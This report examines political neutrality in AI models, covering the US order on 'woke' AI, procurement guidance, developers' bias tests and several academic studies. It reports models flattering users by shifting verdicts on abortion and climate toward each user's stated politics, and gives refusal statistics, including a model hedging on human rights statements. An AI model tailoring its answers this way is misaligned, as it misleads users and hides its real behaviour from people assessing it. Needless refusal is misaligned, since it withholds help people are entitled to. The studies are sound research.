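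DEI is the only ideology the order names. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as saying that "really DEI is the main one". The order's best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which was a plain factual error. But the order's definition of DEI also includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which social scientists both study and debate. An official could treat an accurate summary of research on hiring discrimination as dogma, although the truth-seeking principle would count against that.

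### Guidance and enforcement

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way for users to report biased answers. They can also ask for system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and, under the order, be charged for removing the model. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

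The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for the whole government, has since softened its own version. Its June 2026 draft banned embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause mostly drops this language and requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

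The clause took effect on 19 October. A day later, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles" that GSA had mostly removed, and said compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory.

No agency appears to have ended a contract because of a model's political answers. The government did punish Anthropic, which Trump called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", as NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* reports, but the dispute was over how the government could use Claude. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), Anthropic objected to allowing use for "any lawful" government purpose, and GSA removed the company from its contract programmes after the administration designated it a supply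 chain risk. Other vendors may still have concluded that looking left-wing would cost them money.

### Too much power or too little enforcement

Democrats objected to the order at once. In *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless”*, Senator Markey's office argues that companies with billions of dollars in federal contracts will avoid any answer that might upset the administration, and that the First Amendment forbids such pressure on private speech. The order's defenders can reply that a buyer may choose what it buys. That is a fair answer if the order affects only the models that government uses, but it may also affect the models everyone else uses, because training one model for everyone is cheaper than training a separate one for federal agencies.

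Some of the criticism came from the right. R Street, a free-market think tank, called neutrality a worthy goal that doesn't translate into "concrete, easily enforced public policies". A news report republished by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group, describes people who thought President Biden had gone too far in promoting DEI but worried that a later president could use the same wording against a different set of "dogmas".

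A contractors' coalition quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) says its members that resell other developers' models can't "guarantee model neutrality" in systems they don't control. The final clause left some doubts about vagueness. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

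In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that enforcement is too weak. Vendors test themselves, and agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her organisation and others warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its remarks about "white genocide" and the Holocaust, but the administration kept expanding Grok's use.

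These complaints are compatible, because a vague rule that officials rarely enforce leaves them free to choose whom to enforce it against. If they overlook Grok's conspiracy theories but penalise a model for discussing systemic racism, they will fail to treat like cases alike, even if the penalised model is slanted.

### What the companies tell their models

Timoneda (2026) notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, covers political topics under headings that include "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". The Spec tells models to describe significant views fairly and give each one attention according to how well supported it is. This is close to Wikipedia's rule of due weight.

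Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on reticence. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive ones. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree about values. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so.

Meta has published less detail. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

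Each company has also tested its own models.

| Company | Test | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About 500 prompts, with wording from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | Fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias |
| Anthropic | 1,350 pairs of opposed requests | Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94% |
| Meta | Refusals and strong political lean on debated topics | Llama 4 refused under 2% of prompts, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3 |

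All these results date from 2025, and the companies have released newer models since. OpenAI's figure is a share of all ChatGPT's replies, including recipes and computer code, so the share of political replies with some bias must be higher.

Anthropic's test included competitors' models. Llama 4 was even-handed on only 66% of pairs and refused 9% of requests, several times the refusal rate Meta had reported. The two refusal rates could both be correct, since the companies used different prompts and may have counted different things as refusals.

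### Scoring one pair of requests

An even-handedness test gives a model two requests that differ only in which side they favour. For example, one might ask for an essay arguing that abortion should be legal, and the other for an essay arguing that it should be illegal. Suppose a model replies as follows:

| | Essay for legal abortion | Essay against legal abortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments | Three, each with its own paragraph | Three, two of them in a single sentence |
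| Evidence | Figures on deaths from unsafe abortion | None |
| Caveats | None | A closing paragraph on why many people disagree |

Another model then grades the pair. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Anthropic's procedure, used three grades: A if the replies help the "pro" side more, B if they help the "con" side more, and C if they help both equally or decline both equally. This pair would get an A. It would have got a C if the model had added a similar paragraph of objections to both essays and argued both equally well.

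The final score is the percentage of Cs. A model with 10 As, 4 Bs and 86 Cs scores 86% for even-handedness, as does one with 7 As, 7 Bs and 86 Cs. The first leans towards one side while the second is erratic, and a report that gives only the percentage omits this important difference.

The score also depends on the grader. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models from different developers grade the same replies, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. Two companies' scores therefore aren't comparable unless the same model graded both.

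The chosen grader rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. Unevenness was most common for gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75% of pairs were even-handed, and all 11 models were uneven in the same direction. The climate change requests were for essays supporting and opposing environmental policies. People can oppose a carbon tax without disputing any climate science, so neither essay had to deny well-established facts, which could have justified some unevenness.

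### Slant in readers' eyes and in other languages

A model might pass its developer's test and still seem biased to the people who use it. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least.

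Democrats saw the slant too, so the result is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But readers can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one when the facts suit one party. Perceived slant is therefore better evidence of bias on questions of value, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, than on questions of fact, such as whether it deters murder.

The language of the question also matters. Besides grading pairs, Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write passages for and against 14 topics, along with neutral ones, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, they used software to measure where the neutral passages fell between the model's own arguments for and against. If the neutral passages on immigration read more like the case for it in one language than in another, the model's neutral position differs between those languages.

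Language explained 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and the choice of model explained 12%. No language was more conservative on every topic, so a developer can't correct the problem with one adjustment per language. But all the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the pattern could come from the translations. Only 12% of the total variation was systematic. Most of the rest came from how the researchers worded the request, which is a good reason to distrust a screenshot of a single biased answer.

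Other research on language has produced mixed results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French and found differences between languages large enough to affect comparisons between models. It also cites work from the same year that found very few significant differences.

A model may also be more willing to criticize some targets than others. Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten models with requests such as to write a critical pamphlet. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude wrote pamphlets against Trump and King Charles but not against Thailand's king or China's leader. The requests were in English and appeared to come from Australia,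 where such pamphlets are legal. A test limited to American liberals and conservatives would not have detected this difference.

### Why one system can pass and fail

The tests give different results largely because they measure different things. One hypothetical system declines every request about abortion. A second agrees with any user who has expressed a view and gives everyone else a balanced answer. A third tells everyone that abortion should be legal and argues the other side badly.

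| Measure | Declines everything | Agrees with each user | Always favours legal abortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal: how often it declines | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Content: its average position | Passes, if silence counts as the midpoint | Passes | Fails |
| Even-handedness: paired requests | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Hedging: whether it mentions opposing arguments | Fails | Fails with users who have expressed a view | Fails |
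| Perceived slant: how readers rate its usual answer | Probably passes | Passes | Fails |
| Adaptation: whether its answer changes with the user | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Real models show similar contradictions. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally even-handed, but 46% of Opus's replies included opposing arguments, compared with 28% of Sonnet's. Neither figure is obviously better, because someone who asks whether abortion should be legal probably wants to see opposing arguments, but someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not.

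The system that agrees with each user does well on most of these measures. OpenAI's test could partly detect this behavior, because prompts with strongly political wording reveal something about the user. But each prompt is a single message, and a chatbot can learn much more about a user during a long conversation.

### Different verdicts for different users

Timoneda designed an audit to detect such differences. In each conversation about abortion, a scripted user gradually revealed a view to one of six AI systems. These views ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the system's position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The full study had 7,500 conversations on five topics.

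| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average score for any group of users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate, from few answers |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

Timoneda counts every answer in the middle column as a refusal, even if it explained both sides at length. That is why Claude's refusal rate is 92% here, whereas Anthropic reported 3 to 5% for earlier models when it counted failures to help with a request.

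GPT-5.5 usually gave a view of its own, which is hard to reconcile with having no agenda. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases. Its answers to strong conservatives averaged out to a compromise, but they were divided among liberal, neutral and conservative positions, so it wasn't simply repeating the conservatives' own opinion. The average answers to the two groups were still more than three and a half points apart.

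The evidence of adaptation is strongest for GPT-5.5, because the other systems took so few positions. When Timoneda scored every refusal in the way that would most weaken the pattern, only GPT-5.5 still showed a shift on abortion. A less extreme check also supported the results for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok, but not for Claude.

Claude was also uneven in how often it took a position, doing so in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Users' politics therefore affected whether they got a verdict, though this wasn't simple flattery, since some of the positions were liberal and some conservative.

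The systems do not always adapt their answers to the user's views. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave climate sceptics and people who accepted the science almost identical answers, and all six systems condemned Nazism to a user who sympathised with it. Grok was the main exception on climate change. Its agreement with the scientific consensus averaged 9.64 out of 10 when given no information about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics, so it was less accurate as well as treating users unequally. Every system moved towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which is little cause for concern.

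Looking only at the final question would also miss some of the adaptation. DeepSeek and Mistral usually declined to say whether abortion should be legal, but had sympathised with the user earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek's replies to the user's last statement of opinion scored an average of 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

A new version of a model can respond differently to liberals and conservatives even when its average score barely changes. With refusals scored at the midpoint, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position with strong liberals, it scored 9.2, while Grok 4.3 scored between 3.9 and 4.7. The newer version had stopped agreeing with liberals but still agreed with conservatives.

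Two of the systems tested in the audit, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also served as its judges, though the main results hold with either judge alone. Timoneda reached the systems through developer access or ran them himself, so the consumer apps, which add their own instructions, may behave differently.

Some adaptation to the user is useful. An assistant can discuss Catholic teaching with a Catholic and bodily autonomy with a feminist while giving both the same answer about what the law should be. Someone who asks for the best case for her own view should get it. Fisher and colleagues' reflective neutrality would go further and match each user's leanings, but Timoneda's users hadn't chosen that. They asked a direct question, and an answer that depends on their politics gives them little they didn't already believe.

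Tailoring answers to a user's politics can also mislead her about the assistant. A liberal and a conservative may each find it fair because neither sees the other's answer. Their satisfaction is poor evidence of legitimacy, since the assistant has avoided ruling against either of them. So a study that defines neutrality as approval from both sides has to show both sides the same text.

Developers can train models to flatter users less. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Claude's constitution into 329 separate criteria and rewarded three smaller models for meeting some of them. To detect flattery, they removed the user's stated opinion from a prompt and checked whether the answer changed. Penalising such changes made the models much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics they hadn't been trained on. The researchers could also make the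 models more liberal or more conservative by adjusting other weights in the reward, so the method's neutrality depends on whoever sets those weights.

An agency could run the same check before buying a model, by sending it one question from users who state different views. OMB's guidance suggests testing pairs of political prompts but doesn't mention varying the user. The order may not cover answers that change with the user's views, because it allows judgments that the user prompts. A company could argue that a woman who says she opposes abortion has prompted the verdict she gets.

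## An experiment on answers that opposing sides both approve

In a study published in May 2026, Stray and colleagues showed the same answers to people on both sides of a dispute, so a chatbot couldn't win approval by flattering each side separately. Their definition of neutrality for a chatbot's answers about values gives credit for approval from people who disagree with each other, as the formula behind X's Community Notes does.

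### The most equal approval

The definition starts by discarding any answer that loses to another one, meaning that one side prefers the other answer and the other side likes it at least as much. The remaining answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier. From any of them, the only way to gain approval from one side is to lose it from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

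y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, P(x) is the frontier, and s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. "Argmin" picks the answer with the smallest gap. Stray and colleagues call this maximum equal approval.

Suppose four answers to "Should abortion be legal?" get these invented scores.

| Answer | Supporters of legal abortion | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
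| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argues for legal abortion | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Gives both sides, with a weaker case against | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Gives both sides equally well | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Declines to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | No |

Declining has the smallest gap, but it is ruled out because both sides prefer the third answer. Of the remaining answers, the third has the smallest gap, so it counts as neutral. It is only the best of these four, though, and someone might write a fifth that both sides like more.

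Another possible definition of neutrality is that an answer doesn't change anybody's mind. Stray and colleagues reject this definition because an assistant that followed it would have to hide the facts most likely to persuade the user.

### Twenty disputes and 1,600 answers

The researchers chose 20 disputes that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and used a standard survey question to define two sides of each. For each dispute they adapted ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly worded in favour of either side. The prompts included the simple question of whether abortion should be legal and a question about whether immigration officers could arrest a Spanish-speaking neighbour who had slammed his door.

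Each of the 200 prompts got eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced answer. To write the balanced answer, it shortened the two one-sided answers to paragraphs of equal length and added a neutral opening and closing.

Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four of the disputes and read one answer about each dispute, without knowing which model wrote it. They rated their agreement with seven statements about every answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. On the 0 to 1 scale, "agree" counts as 0.75 and "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5.

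Only about 19 people read each answer, which is too few to say which single answer was the most neutral. The results are about kinds of answers, averaged over many prompts.

### What each side approved of

| Kind of answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
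| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Both sides approved of balanced answers about equally, and these answers met the definition of neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues, far more than any other kind. Each side rated them only 0.06 lower in approval than answers that agreed with the reader. A company could therefore make its chatbot balanced without annoying partisans much.

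Stray and colleagues describe this as high approval, which seems generous. A score of 0.68 lies between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree", so the average reader approved only mildly.

Approval also fell much more on some issues. On abortion, the conservative side's approval was 26% lower when the answer was balanced than when it took their side. On moving money from the police to social services, the liberal side's approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all, since both sides got a paragraph of the same length. That may be right, but paragraphs of the same length can differ in quality. GPT-5.4 wrote both, and it may be worse at arguing against abortion than for it.

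Four of the five models gave default answers that were more popular with liberals, and GPT had the largest gap, at 0.12. Grok's gap was tiny, mainly because its leanings cancelled out. It leaned liberal on abortion and universal basic income, and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Its answers reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues, so being even on average counts for little under the definition, which is an advantage over a test that reports only an average lean.

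Grok's result was very different in an earlier survey of how Americans perceive chatbots' slant. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the survey's researchers, reports that people judged Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025. Grok may have changed between versions, or the difference may come from the two studies' different issues and questions.

Answers to emotionally or politically charged prompts got significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, and the gap was larger for models' default answers. A test that uses only carefully neutral wording will therefore tend to overstate approval of a model's answers. Participants were reading a stranger's question, though, so some of the drop may reflect dislike of the question rather than the answer.

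People rated an answer that argued their own side about as fair as a balanced one. Their agreement that the answer was fair differed by no more than 2% on average. This is a good reason to ask both sides whether an answer is fair, rather than take either side's word for it.

### What people complained about

Participants strongly disliked 14% of one-sided answers, 7% of default answers and 4% of balanced ones. They also had to explain what they liked or disliked, and the researchers used an AI model to sort these comments by reason.

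Of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% called it one-sided, although it gave both sides equal space, and 45% said it oversimplified the issue. A fifth found it unclear, twice the rate for default answers, and 10% accused it of false balance. These percentages come from only about 150 comments.

One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". This person objects to treating the other side as worth hearing, so no rewriting would satisfy them. Others complained that answers applied cost-benefit reasoning to moral questions, which they found dehumanising. That complaint is easier to fix, because an answer about abortion can explain that opponents of abortion believe a fetus has a right to life, instead of listing that belief as one cost among several.

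### Approval without accuracy

The definition would work badly on questions of fact. For example, an answer about homeopathy that homeopaths and doctors approved of equally would probably resemble Wikipedia's early article on the subject.

Answers about values also contain factual claims. An answer about a $15 minimum wage will usually include a claim about jobs, and the study didn't check whether such claims were true. Stray and colleagues hypothesise that approval will favour accuracy, but this depends on readers objecting to misleading arguments from the other side.

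That is plausible where opponents know the subject well. But readers can penalize only the errors they notice, so an answer loses no approval for a false claim that both sides believe.

The definition might also reward answers that are pleasant but vague. Stray and colleagues expect people to give low ratings to a weak version of their own case, and the complaints about generic talking points give this some support. But none of the eight kinds of answer was deliberately vague, so the study can't rule out that a warm paragraph about how thoughtful people disagree would have scored higher than the balanced answers.

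The participants were paid American volunteers, mostly women, with an average age of 40. Conservatives were hard to recruit, so the researchers raised their pay from $2.25 to $3. Age, sex and ethnicity made little difference to the ratings, so the sample is less of a concern than the setting. Participants imagined an AI answering someone else, and none of the balanced answers ruled against anyone, so the study is weak evidence about legitimacy. Approval was correlated with agreement that "I can trust this AI", but fewer people agreed with that statement than approved of the answers.

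### Who counts as a side

Critics of formal equality argue that treating a strong group and a weak group the same preserves the strong group's advantage. Stray and colleagues answer that their rule helps smaller sides because it gives each side equal weight regardless of its size. They add that the two sides often disagree about which has more power, and that openly favouring one would drive the other to a different source.

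This protects a side with few members, but it doesn't protect a small group within a side. Transgender people, for example, are probably a small fraction of the respondents on either side of the question of whether transgender athletes should compete according to their sex at birth. An answer could offend nearly all of them and hardly change either side's average.

For issues with more than two positions, Stray and colleagues suggest a method that picks k positions to represent a population of n people and guarantees a place to any like-minded group of at least n/k people. With four positions, a group would need a quarter of the population. That might work for health care, but on a religious question it would not guarantee a place to Jehovah's Witnesses, Sikhs or most other faiths in the United States.

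They are less worried about fringe views. They argue that a dangerous idea is no longer fringe once enough people hold it to create a recognisable controversy, and that people shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make an exception for cases like incitement to violence. This is reasonable for values, though it makes an idea's popularity the test of whether an assistant should present it.

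### Covering every view

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative measure that handles more than two positions. They named it the OvertonScore after the "Overton window", the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. An answer's coverage is the number of viewpoints it represents divided by the number of viewpoints people hold, and a model's score is its average coverage over many questions.

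In the experiment, 1,209 Americans each wrote their view on three questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented them. Software then grouped people who had voted alike. An answer counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

On gun control, for example, the software found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33. One of the two was the majority's wish for stricter laws, so the score rises to 0.66 when viewpoints are weighted by popularity. The other seven models covered none. Across all 60 questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Choosing the best answer for each viewpoint from all eight models would have raised coverage only to 0.69.

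The low scores partly reflect how finely the software divided people. Each question had about 60 respondents, yet the software found 17 viewpoints on defunding the police and 19 on firing government workers, an average of three or four people per viewpoint. On universal basic income, at least one "viewpoint" seems to have belonged to a single person. It isn't obvious that a short answer should represent all of these.

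Stray and colleagues object that adding another view can never lower an OvertonScore, even if the answer becomes long and tiresome or loses another group's approval. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, suggests pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold. If people hold six views and an answer presents eight, four of which match, its coverage is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 and its validity is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Measuring validity would discourage padding, though someone still has to decide which views count as ones people hold.

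A model that covers more viewpoints can also look less neutral. On the political questions, o4-mini had the best OvertonScore, but Americans in the earlier survey had rated it the second most slanted model. Across the seven models in both studies, those that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41), though seven models are too few for this to mean much by itself. A more reliable finding, from *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, is that models present a narrower range of views once a user has revealed a belief.

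The OvertonScore seems better suited to "What happens after death?", which has many answers and no two main sides. Maximum equal approval seems better for "Should abortion be legal?", where a user mostly needs to see the two main cases argued well.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues point out that even tolerance and moderation take a side, and argue that nobody can verify neutrality. Judging it by its consequences means predicting an answer's effects on politics, and judging it by intent means knowing what the developer was trying to do. In addition, people with their own views produce and select the data that models learn from.

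Stray and colleagues mostly agree, and accept that an assistant probably can't avoid taking some view. Their definition avoids the problem of verification, because a survey can measure approval and no one has to guess at intentions or distant effects. But it still isn't neutral, because giving both sides equal weight assumes that both deserve a hearing, which the opponent of school vouchers denied.

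Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and set out eight ways to do it. Besides those already described, such as refusal and avoidance, these include reasonable pluralism, which means presenting all the reasonable views. They warn that this can overload readers or give weak views undeserved credibility. For whole systems, they propose a "political nutrition label" that lists a model's leanings. They also think a market with many differently biased models could be roughly neutral even if no single model is. This would be demanding for users, who would have to consult several chatbots and know how each one leans.

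The experiment also tested when models present several views. GPT-4o did so 99.3% of the time on contested political opinions, as intended. Statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights were meant to get a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on them 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o itself classified the answers, and both models are now old. The test still shows a gap in any definition based on balance. Almost nobody wants a balanced answer on whether slavery is wrong, for example, so someone has to decide first which questions call for balance.

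### Rewording the news

The balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' study differed from the one-sided ones in content as well as tone. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested how much effect wording has when the argument stays roughly the same. They used ten opinion headlines, each with a short description, from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, and chose ones that conservatives had found especially untrustworthy.

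In the first experiment, an AI model replaced emotional words in headlines with milder ones. One headline described a Trump order as an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act, and the model changed "attack" to "criticism". The 176 conservatives who took part trusted the milder headlines no more than the originals and were no more open to considering the headlines' perspective.

In the second, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a style meant to suit conservatives. The original headline called Trump's order "a license to discriminate", while the new one said that people viewed the change as permitting discrimination. This time conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 on a 7-point scale, and liberals' trust rose by 0.16. The effect was strongest among people who distrusted the media, who are usually the hardest to reach.

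Much of this rewording was attribution, the same change that Jimmy Wales wanted in the "Gaza genocide" article. The experiment suggests that attribution can win a little trust from opponents without losing any from supporters. But the model changed other things too, and "viewed as" doesn't identify who holds the view. When other conservatives compared the old and new versions side by side, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38% of comparisons, against 24% for the simple word swaps. Some of the added trust may therefore have come from slight changes in meaning. The researchers also didn't test how liberals respond to reworded headlines from a conservative outlet.

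Feroz and Kunst repeated both experiments with AI models playing the part of each participant. This matters for the other studies because surveys are slow and expensive. Stray and colleagues suggest testing new answers on simulated respondents, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that an AI judge ranked models much as people did. The simulated readers in the news experiments were less reliable. All six models predicted that the word swaps would work, and three predicted that liberals would react badly to the rephrased headlines, though liberals in fact trusted those headlines slightly more.
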